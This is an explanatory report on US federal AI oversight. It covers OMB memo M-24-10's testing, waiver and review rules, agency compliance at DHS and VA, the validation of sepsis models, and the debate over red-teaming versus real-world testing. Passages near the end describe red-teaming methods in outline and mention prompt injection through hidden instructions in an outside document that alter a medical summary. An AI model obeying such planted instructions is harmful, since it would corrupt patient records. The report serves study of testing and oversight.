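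Vendors had objected to documenting their training data, citing its size and their trade secrets. OMB agreed to accept a sufficient description where an agency could not get the data, but it kept training data in the rules because flaws in that data affect how the AI performs later.

Next, an office not directly involved in developing the AI had to review the impact assessment and test results. Agencies had to make this independent evaluation part of an existing approval process, such as the Authorization to Operate, the formal permission a federal computer system needs before it can run.

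Once the AI was in use, the agency had to monitor it for declining performance and for changes in its effect on rights and safety. People also had to review it at least once a year and after any significant modification, and each review had to include a new real-world test. In response to comments, OMB separated the monitoring, which is mostly technical, from the human review, in which people check whether circumstances have changed. The fraud tool shows why both are needed. If fraud falls from 1% of claims to 0.5%, the tool's precision drops from 16% to about 9%, even though the software has not changed and checking its sensitivity and specificity would reveal no problem.

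Operators also needed training, partly to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. A caseworker who has heard that the tool is "95% accurate" may assume that nearly every claimant it flags is guilty.

For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to assess, in a real-world context, whether the AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 claimants belong to group A and 2,000 to group B, with the same fraud rate in both. The tool wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants in group A and 9% in group B, or about 317 and 178 people. The total is still 495 false alarms, and overall specificity is still 95%. Only a separate count for each group shows that an honest person in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged.

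The agency then had to reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decreased equity. It had to stop using the AI for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. The memo also told agencies to check for proxies. A postal code, for example, can stand in for race even after race is removed from the data.

This test needs demographic data, which agencies often lack. Some commenters warned that collecting it would mean a slow approval process under the Paperwork Reduction Act, while others did not want agencies to hold more personal data. OMB limited the test to what agencies could do with data to which they had "ready access." An agency with no record of its claimants' race could therefore have trouble running the comparison. In its *Comments on OMB 2023 0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023), the Center for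 Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had asked for more detailed guidance on this kind of testing. The final memo does not specify how large a disparity must be to count as significant.

People affected by rights-impacting AI also had some protection against errors that the tests missed. An agency had to tell a claimant when AI had led it to judge a transaction fraudulent and, where practicable, offer a human review. Claimants could often choose to have a person decide instead of the AI, but not when the agency used the AI only to detect fraud.

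### Extensions, waivers and findings

An agency that could not or did not want to complete the minimum practices had three ways to keep using its AI.

| Way out | Who decided | Grounds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | OMB, at the agency's request | The use could not feasibly comply by December 1, 2024 | One year at most, with no renewal |
| Waiver of one or more practices | The agency's chief AI officer | The practice would increase overall risks to rights or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations | None, but the agency had to certify it every year |
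| Finding that a listed use does not qualify | The agency's chief AI officer | The use does not meet the definition of rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI | None, but the agency had to certify it every year |

Agencies had to request extensions before October 15, 2024, and explain how they would limit the risks in the meantime and eventually comply. An extension gave an agency more time to adopt all the practices, while a waiver could permanently remove the requirement to follow a single practice. For example, a dam operator might seek a waiver by arguing that taking a flood-control system offline for tests would endanger people downstream.

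To grant a waiver or make a finding, the chief AI officer had to assess the risks of the specific system in its specific setting, and could not delegate the decision. One decision could cover several systems if they were closely related and had nearly identical risks. The agency had to report each decision to OMB within 30 days, with supporting evidence, and publish a summary of the decision and its justification. The memo did not require OMB's approval for either type of decision.

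Commenters had complained that this gave the officers too much discretion, and proposed putting time limits on waivers or ending them. OMB kept the waivers and added the yearly certification and the public summaries.

Agencies also had a less noticed way to avoid the rules. They had to report a finding that an AI use fell outside the memo's definitions only if its purpose was on OMB's lists. For any other use, agency staff compared the AI with the definitions, and if they decided it did not qualify, the memo required no comparable report. The phrase "a principal basis" in the definitions left them plenty of room for judgment.

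### A reviewer from the same agency

The agency made every decision described so far except those about extensions. It judged whether a use qualified, designed the test, set the acceptable level of risk and reviewed the results. *Civil Society Letter re White House OMB RFC* (2023), a response to the draft that was published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that neither Biden's order nor the draft made federal AI use accountable to anyone outside the executive branch.

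OMB's main safeguard was the rule that the reviewer "must not have been directly involved in the system's development." This prevented the team that built an AI from approving it. The rule did much less when an agency bought an AI that a vendor had developed, because, read literally, it excluded hardly anyone at the agency. The manager who chose the product and committed part of the budget to it could be the reviewer. The rule for the yearly reviews was stricter and also excluded anyone directly involved in operating the system.

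The reviewer could also be the chief AI officer, who could grant the waivers and whose duties under the memo included promoting AI and removing barriers to its use. Agencies could make an official who already had another job the chief AI officer, such as the chief information officer, whose office may run the systems under review. *Response to Docket OMB 2023 0020* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommended against such double roles at large agencies and warned that officers without clear authority over budgets or approvals might be unable to prevent risky uses. The final memo told the officers to set up controls against non-compliant AI, but still allowed double roles.

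The independent reviewer had to read the agency's documents, including the test results, but did not have to repeat the test or examine the raw data. If the agency had tested the fraud tool on a sample in which half the cases were fraudulent and reported only the precision, the reviewer would need to know enough statistics to ask about the sample.

OMB could have caught such mistakes, since agencies had to document their work and provide the records on request, but its routine questions were about procedure. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to report whether they had a process for testing and monitoring each rights-impacting or safety-impacting use, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. An agency could truthfully report that it had such a process even if the AI had failed its test.

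Friedler and Selbst defend the deference to agencies, arguing that medical staff at a health agency are better placed to judge a diagnostic tool than budget officials at the White House. They compare M-24-10 with Canada's system, in which a department fills in a questionnaire that produces a risk score. The score determines which safeguards the department needs and who must sign off. The Treasury Board, OMB's Canadian counterpart, must approve systems at the highest of the four risk levels. Canada also requires departments to publish the completed assessments.

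In Canada, a department can lower its score by promising safeguards. OMB avoided this weakness by requiring every practice in M-24-10 unless the agency had an exemption. But Canada's system also shows that a government can defer to experts and still have someone outside the agency decide on the riskiest uses. OMB did not seek such a role in approving AI, and it rejected requests to make agencies publish their source code, training data and technical analyses. The objection that agencies graded themselves is therefore largely correct. The independence rule separated the reviewer from the developer, but both could report to leaders who wanted the AI to go ahead.

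### Red-team results in purchases of generative AI

M-24-10 also encouraged agencies to write risk management requirements into contracts for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The memo recommended this particularly for dual-use foundation models, the class of models whose developers reported to the Commerce Department. The contract could require adequate testing and safeguards, along with the results of internal or external tests, including red-teaming.

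M-24-10's examples of what to test for were discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe and deceptive outputs. These are more relevant to a public agency than the biological weapons and software exploits covered in the developers' reports. For example, a chatbot that invents a deadline for disability claims can harm applicants even when no user is malicious. The memo also did not provide for passing the developers' confidential reports to agencies that bought their models, so an agency that wanted red-team results had to get them from the seller.

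The draft recommended "external AI red teaming." The final version also accepted internal tests, which made the evidence less independent, but unlike the draft, it called for the results. An agency that reads how testers broke a model can try the same methods on its own version.

Red-team results could not replace the real-world test. If an agency used a chatbot to help decide claims, it still had to show that the chatbot worked on the agency's own claims. The memo also advised agencies to check contractors' statements about performance by testing the AI in the setting where they planned to use it. In September 2024, OMB issued a separate memo on buying AI, M-24-18. Friedler and Selbst quote it as requiring agencies to ensure that their purchases comply with M-24-10's risk management rules.

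### What changed from the draft

OMB received 208 written comments on the draft. The final memo applied to fewer uses, but was stricter about the evidence and the exemptions.

| | Draft, November 2023 | Final memo, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting AI | "A basis" for a decision that affects an individual or community | "A principal basis" for a decision about a specific individual or entity |
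| Proof of benefits and reduced risks | "To the extent practicable" | No such qualification |
| Extensions | For a "limited and defined duration" | One year at most, with no renewal |
| Waivers | Valid for as long as the agency used the AI, with a reassessment if conditions changed significantly | Yearly certification and a public summary |
| Deadline | August 1, 2024 | December 1, 2024 |

Removing communities from the definition could affect policing. Software that forecasts crime by neighborhood may send more patrols to some streets without naming anyone. Crime forecasting is on the rights list, but a chief AI officer could argue that a forecast about a place is not a decision about "a specific individual or entity" and so falls outside the definition. The draft's wording would have made that argument much harder.

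OMB moved the deadline because many commenters thought August was too early. They pointed out that OMB's guidance on buying AI was not due until September, so agencies would have had to make purchased systems comply before learning what to put in their contracts.

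## How agencies met the December 2024 deadline

The deadline for the minimum practices was December 1, 2024, eight months after OMB issued M-24-10. Agencies then had until December 16 to report their AI uses to OMB, which combined the reports into one public list. On December 17, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) covered 37 agencies and 1,757 uses. The agencies had classed 227 of those uses as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. By January 23, 2025, OMB had revised the totals to 41 agencies and 2,133 uses, with 351 in those categories.

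The whole increase came from four agencies missing from the first count: the Departments of Justice, Education and Transportation, and the National Credit Union Administration. Justice accounted for all 124 of the added uses that could affect rights or safety. Such uses made up 13% of federal AI uses in the December count, but that count excluded Justice, which runs the FBI and the federal prisons. With Justice included, the share is 16%.

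| Agency (January 23, 2025) | AI uses | Impacting rights or safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 | 63% |
| Justice | 240 | 124 | 52% |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 19% |
| Agency for International Development | 137 | 17 | 12% |
| Social Security Administration | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 | 1% |
| Interior | 180 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the Veterans Affairs uses were medical. A spokesperson quoted in Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) said that many were devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration and had gone through the same testing as devices in other hospitals. That testing did not replace the real-world test that M-24-10 required.

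Twenty-five of the 41 agencies listed no impacting uses. That is unsurprising for the Trade and Development Agency, which had only four AI uses. The Tennessee Valley Authority's zero is harder to interpret. The authority runs dams and a power grid and listed 39 AI uses, and OMB presumed that AI controlling dams or grids was safety-impacting. The authority's AI may have done only minor jobs, or its staff may have read "a principal basis" narrowly, and the totals fit either explanation.

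### How many uses complied

In *AI in Action*, the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana (2025), reported that by December 16 agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of their impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. These figures are based on the first count of 227 uses, which excluded the Justice Department, so up to about 45 uses had no impact assessment and up to about 68 had no independent evaluation. Not all of these uses broke the rules, since some were not yet in operation and others had extensions.

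Martorana gave no figure for real-world testing, although OMB had asked agencies about it for every impacting use. She also gave no government-wide total for extensions, which OMB had granted "in select cases," and did not mention waivers. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did publish its own numbers.

### Homeland Security's decisions

In *AI at DHS*, Eric Hysen (2024), chief AI officer at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), counted 39 safety- or rights-impacting AI uses on December 16, five more than OMB's table shows for the department.

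| Status on December 16, 2024 | Uses |
|---|---|
| In use and compliant, with face recognition or face capture | 14 |
| In use and compliant, other | 10 |
| In use under an extension | 5 |
| Not yet in use | 10 |

The safety-impacting uses included software that looks for contraband in suitcases, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. The rights-impacting uses included monitoring social media and assessing the risk posed by individuals.

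Hysen granted no waivers for AI in use. OMB gave the five extensions, each until December 1, 2025:

- CBP Translate, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers use for informal conversations;
- Babel and Fivecast ONYX, which search social media and other public sources for information on people who already interest CBP officers;
- the Passive Body Scanner, which looks for objects hidden on pedestrians and can lead to a pat-down;
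- the Video Analysis Tool, which crops faces from video evidence so that investigators can compare them with federal databases.

Hysen said the department still needed information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. Officers kept using these tools on real people while the department sought that information.

Hysen did not name any AI that the department had stopped using because it failed a test. The department planned to drop Fivecast ONYX in 2025, but for budget reasons. The advocacy group Just Futures Law found, in Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*, that DHS had shut down a handful of AI programs by the end of 2024, including Asylum Text Analytics. The timing fits the deadline but does not prove that DHS shut them down because of the minimum practices.

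Hysen also decided that 27 uses on OMB's presumed lists did not meet the memo's definitions. One was the AI in CBP's border surveillance towers, which judges whether a detected object is a person. Agents review every alert before acting, so he concluded that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision about someone's rights. He said he would decide differently if the AI predicted who was a smuggler or sent agents out automatically. He still told CBP to complete the minimum practices by February 1, 2025, because of public interest in the towers.

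Hysen read the definition more broadly for the Hurricane Score, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to estimate whether a person released from detention will stop complying with electronic monitoring. He classed the score as rights-impacting because officers treat it as one factor among many. His reading protected more people than the phrase "a principal basis" required, and another chief AI officer could have used the same phrase to exclude the score.

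A second ICE tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, recommends whether to detain people after an immigration arrest. Hysen found that it only applies rules written by people and so was not AI under M-24-10. The tool therefore needed no real-world test under the memo, unlike the Hurricane Score.

Several offices reviewed Hysen's decisions, including those for privacy and civil rights and that of the chief information officer. Hysen was also the chief information officer, the double role that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had warned about.

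### The bias test of the Hurricane Score

The review of the Hurricane Score found that ICE had not tested it enough for bias. Hysen's team and ICE then compared the scores with what people had done, to see whether accuracy varied by age, gender or nation of origin. Hysen reported that the score "does not exhibit demographic bias" and cleared it for continued use.

Here the review process clearly produced a test that ICE had not adequately done before, and the test used real outcomes. But Hysen published no sample size, error rates or definition of a meaningful difference. Groups can also be treated unequally even when the score is equally accurate for each. Suppose the score is wrong about 100 people in each of two groups of 1,000, making it 90% accurate for both. In one group, 90 of those errors could be people wrongly rated as likely to abscond, compared with only 10 in the other.

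### The face recognition tests

DHS published far more about face recognition. On January 17, 2025, it released results for eight of the 14 uses it had identified. HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS's Use of Facial Recognition* lists five at CBP, two at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and one in investigations of child sexual abuse. DHS did this work under an internal directive from September 2023, a month before Biden signed his order, so the work was not a result of M-24-10.

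The best-described test covered TSA's CAT-2 machines, which photograph travelers at airport checkpoints and compare the photos with those on their IDs. More than 1,600 volunteers took part in what the department called a scenario test, where people use a complete system in a staged version of its normal setting. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that the photographing and the matching each worked more than 99% of the time. The process took 23 seconds on average, and under 30 seconds for every demographic group.

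Results differed somewhat between groups, as MeriTalk reported:

| System | Step measured | Higher success rate | Lower success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSA's CAT-2 | Matching | Over 99%, white volunteers | 98%, Black volunteers |
| CBP technologies | Matching | Over 99%, lighter skin | 98%, darker skin |
| CBP's Global Entry portals | Matching | Over 99%, other ages | 97%, ages 18 to 30 |
| TSA's PreCheck prototype | Detecting a face | 97%, best group | 88%, worst group |

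Testing the whole PreCheck prototype revealed a problem that a test of the matching software alone would have missed. Matching was more than 99% accurate, but the separate algorithm that first checked that the photo contained a face worked only 93% of the time overall, and less often for volunteers with darker skin. TSA introduced a manual way to take the photo, which added two or three seconds, and planned to try new algorithms.

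DHS could not say whether the smaller gaps at CBP were real. In a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS releases 'comprehensive' report on use of face biometric systems*, the department said it had designed this round of testing to reliably detect only differences of 5% or more.

The difficulty is the number of volunteers. Suppose a machine recognizes 99% of one group and 98% of another, with 400 volunteers in each. It fails four people in the first group and eight in the second, and a difference of four people could easily be chance. For an 80% chance of detecting such a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of volunteers needed in each group is:

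n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. The rest of the formula depends on the two failure rates, 1% and 2%.

A gap of one percentage point here means that the machine fails people in one group twice as often as people in the other. A test designed to detect differences of five points might even miss a gap between a 5% failure rate in one group and 1% in another. The results are therefore good evidence that the systems had no large demographic gap in matching, but much weaker evidence that they treated every group equally.

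### The test facility and the airport

Hysen wrote that the technology worked more than 99% of the time "for fully operational systems." The phrase describes the systems' status, not where DHS tested them. DHS tested the most significant uses at its Maryland Test Facility. Together, the eight reviews drew on DHS's own tests, third-party tests, and statistics from systems in operation.

TSA had also done some field testing of CAT-2, which officials described to Nextgov in January 2024 as limited. They said the department's scientists analyzed how well the machines matched faces. The machines delete a photo after a match and do not automatically store data, so TSA has to change the system to log data for a test. Not keeping data protects travelers' privacy but makes checkpoint performance harder to study. Comparing racial groups is easier in a test facility, where volunteers can state their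 race.

A staged checkpoint may still lack the glare, crowding and haste of a real one. In April 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Biometric Identification Technologies* that accuracy had improved in laboratory research, particularly for face recognition, but that gaps remained in understanding real-world performance. The Maryland tests narrowed that gap by using complete systems and ordinary people, but they still fell slightly short of the real-world test in M-24-10.

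The 2023 directive was on the department's website on February 14, 2025, and disappeared soon afterward, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*. Its removal left the public unsure whether the testing requirement still applied, though removing a page does not cancel a directive.

### What the inventories left out

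For most federal AI, the public got an inventory entry and no test report. OMB asked agencies, in a multiple-choice question, whether they had tested each rights-impacting or safety-impacting use in an operational or real-world environment. An agency could answer without giving the number of cases, the error rate or the result. OMB also asked whether information about a use, including performance metrics, was available for review within the agency, but did not request the metrics in that question.

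Agencies also had to keep retired uses on the list and give the date each was retired. The form had no question about the reason, so readers could not tell whether a use was retired because it failed its test or because its funding ran out.

Agencies disclosed more in their 2024 inventories than before. Homeland Security reported 17 pieces of information per AI use in 2023 and 54 in 2024, including a description of the main risks for rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses. OMB also barred agencies from withholding a use to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

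Auditors had found more basic errors in earlier lists. In February 2024, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that DHS did not verify whether it had described each use correctly. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is 'not accurate'* (2024) explains that one of the two cybersecurity uses DHS had listed was not AI. Two entries are a small sample, but an agency needs to know which of its tools are AI before it can know which ones to test. Hysen acknowledged in December that past inventories had included technology that was not AI and ideas that nobody had put into practice. His staff reviewed every entry again for the 2024 list.

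Early in 2025, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general credited the department with assessing its subagencies' AI uses but identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). The Interior Department had listed 180 AI uses and classed none as safety-impacting or rights-impacting. Its inspector general's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development and Operations* (2025), published in July, described the department's AI technology and policies as of October 2024, before the deadline. It noted that an executive order of January 20, 2025, had since rescinded most of the requirements.

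## What each test can detect, and the dispute over which to require

A single AI system could fall under both duties. For example, clinicians at a veterans' hospital might use a large language model to summarize patients' medical records. If the model is powerful enough, its developer has to report red-team results to the Commerce Department. If the summaries are a principal basis for treatment decisions, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has to test the tool on its own records with its own staff.

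VA staff already use AI this way. The department gives them two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts (written instructions for the chatbots) that staff had shared in an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarizing and six for other purposes.

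VA never classified either chatbot as a use that needed testing before deployment, though it did require such testing for Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a chatbot composes new text instead of finding links to existing pages.

### What a red team would find

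A red team could test a model on the four subjects in Biden's order without using any medical records. Biologists might ask the model how to grow a pathogen and judge whether its answers would help a novice. Security specialists might ask it to find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it. The testers would try many phrasings, connect the model to software tools and, if the developer allowed it, use a version without safeguards.

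The essay *AI as systems, not just models* puts the logic of such tests in a formula. Let *m* be a model, S(*m*) the set of all systems that someone could build on it, and φ(*s*) the score of one of those systems on a test. Then:

reported score of *m* ≈ the maximum of φ(*s*) over all *s* in S(*m*)

A system here means the model together with its instructions, tools and other software. For dangerous capabilities, the maximum is the most harmful thing anyone could get the model to do. Testers can try only some of the systems that could be built around a model, so they may underestimate the maximum. One working exploit proves that the model can write exploits, but a month of failed attempts is much weaker evidence that it can't.

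The hospital uses only one of those systems, and the maximum provides little information about that one. For example, a model that could not help a terrorist can still leave a penicillin allergy out of a summary.

### What a test with real records and staff would find

To test the summaries, the hospital would sample its records, including very long ones and some with contradictory medication lists. Clinicians would produce summaries with their own prompts during ordinary shifts. Colleagues would then compare each summary with the full record and count the omissions, the hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and how many of these errors the first clinician had caught.

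In a study that the inspector general cites, Asgari and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5% in AI-written clinical text. They judged 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions to be major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

These rates sound low, but a summary contains many sentences. If 1.5% of sentences are hallucinated and 44% of those are major, about 0.66% of sentences contain a major hallucination. For a summary of 20 sentences, and treating errors as independent:

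1 − (1 − 0.0066)^20 ≈ 12%

About one summary in eight would then contain a major hallucination. The hospital's own error rate could be much higher or lower, partly because the prompt's wording affects it. VA did not review the prompts its staff shared, so a test of one carefully written prompt would be weak evidence of how the others perform.

Even a very large test of this kind would not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon, because clinicians have no reason to ask about that. The table compares what the two kinds of test would detect.

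| Problem | Red-teaming for weapons and cyber capability | Test with real records and staff |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a novice usable help with a pathogen | Likely to find it, given expert testers and enough time | Would miss it |
| The model can write a working exploit for hospital software | Likely to find it, with the right tools | Would miss it |
| Summaries often leave out allergies | Would miss it | Likely to find it |
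| Summaries are worse for patients with long records | Would miss it | Would find it if the sample has enough long records |
| Busy staff do not notice errors | Would miss it | Would find it if staff work as they normally do |
| A document from outside contains hidden instructions that alter the summary | Would find it only if the team also attacks the hospital's system | Would miss it unless someone plants such a document |

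Both tests could miss the last problem, called prompt injection, because the developer's team may never see the hospital's system and the hospital's clinicians are not trying to attack it.

### Harm after passing both tests

Suppose the red team finds no dangerous capability, and the hospital then checks 200 summaries and finds no serious error. The tool could still make a serious error in one of every 500 summaries. At that rate, a sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none. The hospital would need to check about 1,500 summaries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious error. If the tool produces 300 summaries a day, the hospital can expect about four serious errors a week.

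Staff may also read every summary closely during the test but only skim them after six months without trouble. If someone then copies a false diagnosis from a summary into the patient's record and the next summary repeats it, a reviewer who compares that summary with the record will find no discrepancy, because the record now contains the same error.

M-24-10 required monitoring and yearly retests partly to catch problems that arise after deployment. But VA had no way to identify which notes its chatbots had helped write. The VA Office of Inspector General searched the department's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. The search could have missed harm caused by the chatbots, because VA's lead on AI and patient safety said a safety manager might file an incident under another category without identifying AI's role. VA agreed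 to write guidance by April 2027 on performance checks before deployment and monitoring afterward.

### How far a developer's test carries over to a hospital

Some of the best evidence for local testing comes from a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

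In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine. Its area under the curve was 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

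In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. The Michigan team considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical use. Testing on more patients would not have fixed the problem, because Epic would still have been measuring how well the model predicted billing codes.

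Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own data. It outperformed the first version in all four. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own figures from three sites. Epic's figures were fair this time, but performance still varied considerably between health systems. The table shows each system's results when it set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

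| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Score that triggers an alert | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The formula from the fraud example would not have been enough here because it adjusts a vendor's figure only for how common the problem is. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet MetroHealth's alerts were right more often because specificity also differed between the hospitals. Only local data could have revealed that using Emory's threshold of 37 at Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

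### How far a model's score carries over to its users

The sepsis studies measured the software's predictions. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues that instead tested people using chatbots. Nearly 1,300 online participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as one in which a young man gets a severe headache after a night out. They had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to the hospital. One group used a chatbot, and the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

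The chatbot users did not make better decisions than the control group, although the models did far better on standard tests without human users. Participants often did not know what information the chatbot needed. Small changes in the wording of a question could produce very different answers, and the chatbots mixed good and bad advice, which participants struggled to tell apart.

The trial shows that a model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people do when they use it. It is weaker evidence about hospital staff, because the participants were members of the public, and a nurse knows which symptoms matter and can recognize some bad advice. The participants were also acting out written scenarios, so the trial was itself a staged test. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details.

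### What counts as red-teaming

Most evidence on red-teaming is about how people do it, because companies publish few of their results. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including those for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. It found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what the results should lead to.

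Some teams consisted of specialists, and two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. Other teams consisted of paid members of the public or event visitors, who spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Testers with little time tended to return to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, which left harder attacks untested. A company could have reported any of these exercises to the Commerce Department as red-teaming.

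All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers instead made or proposed fixes, often described in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. Those decisions may have been right, since a developer may be able to fix a problem before release. But Feffer and colleagues warned that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, and that an external team usually lacks the power to block one.

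They concluded that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater." They still thought it had some use, since in every exercise it revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their criticism applies most strongly to the broad definition in Biden's order. A narrower instruction, such as testing whether a novice can get further toward a biological weapon with the model than with a search engine, would be much less vague. The order's interim list named subjects but set no such tasks.

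### The case for putting the setting of use first

In 2023, civil rights groups focused on the agency duty. The Legal Defense Fund told OMB that requiring minimum practices before an agency could use AI "holds promise," including for law enforcement technology (LDF, 2023). The American Civil Liberties Union also wanted OMB to limit agencies' discretion to avoid the practices (ACLU, 2023). In March 2025, it joined a coalition that asked the new administration to keep the practices.

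The nonprofit Upturn (2023) based its argument on model multiplicity, the fact that developers can usually build several models that are equally accurate at a task but treat groups differently. If an agency's tool wrongly flags Black claimants more often than white ones, an equally accurate tool with a smaller gap probably exists, but the agency will look for it only if it measures the gap. Upturn noted that researchers had already found ways to reduce racial disparities in the models the Internal Revenue Service uses to choose taxpayers for audits.

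Some agencies that lack demographic data already estimate race from people's surnames and addresses. Upturn therefore also wanted OMB to allow a waiver of the discrimination test only if the law barred an agency from collecting the data and no other method would work. OMB's final memo, with its "ready access" limit, required less.

An opinion piece from the research program AlgoSoc (2023) criticized the focus on advanced models at that November's Bletchley Park AI summit. It said Biden had partly adopted this "frontier model" agenda and that the policy discussion looked increasingly like "safety washing."

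The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more developed critique in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024). They argued that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about a deadline that links to a malicious web page. A model that refused to write any such message would be useless for marketing. Similarly, they argued that information about pathogens is already online, and that the hard part of making a biological weapon is obtaining materials and growing the organism without killing it or getting infected.

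Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from this that defenses against misuse should mostly be outside the model, such as in email filters. They also argued that red-teaming cannot establish whether someone could misuse a model, because someone always could. They thought it should instead provide early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They wanted third parties to lead it, because a developer that discovers an ability it cannot remove would have to admit to releasing a dangerous product.

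This criticism has limited force against the developer duty. Section 4.2 required developers to report red-team results to the government, which could use them as the kind of early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted, and it did not treat the results as proof of safety. Their argument about incentives is a stronger objection, because the order let developers choose and run the tests.

Their essay also applies less to medical summaries than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse and explicitly excludes people's overreliance on flawed medical advice, a problem they thought it made sense to address by studying models. A hospital could sensibly use a study of models to reject bad ones before paying for a test with its own staff.

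### The case for testing before release

People worried about catastrophic misuse started from a different problem. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) wrote that many proposals for regulating advanced AI failed to confront "the technical and strategic realities of safely creating powerful AI."

Any useful test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons has to take place before release, with experts playing the attacker. A hospital can try an AI tool in one clinic, watch for errors and withdraw it if there are too many. A similar pilot with honest users would not reveal a model's usefulness for weapons, and testers cannot give the model to would-be terrorists to find out. The first failure might kill thousands of people, and nobody can recall a model once its weights have been published or stolen.

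Acting on the model can also be efficient, because a developer that removes a dangerous ability removes it for every customer. Customers testing their own systems would be unlikely to look for that ability. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, supporters of governing models argue that steps taken during training and release can reduce the risks of later uses.

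This argument depends on how much a model adds to what an attacker could do anyway. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that laboratory work is the main obstacle, a chatbot that recites facts about pathogens adds little. They criticized an OpenAI study for measuring access to information but not whether AI could help someone obtain a laboratory and materials. Their objection is a reason to test for practical help with laboratory work before release, but not a reason to wait for evidence from the field.

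The groups therefore disagreed mainly about which harms deserved officials' attention first. Civil rights groups could point to people whom faulty systems were already harming. Those worried about catastrophe had far less evidence of past harm, but they feared events so severe that a government should not wait for one to happen before acting. How often a harm has occurred is a good guide to priorities when the harm is frequent and limited, as with wrongly stopped benefits, but not when a single case could be a disaster.

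### Complementary duties and the private hospital

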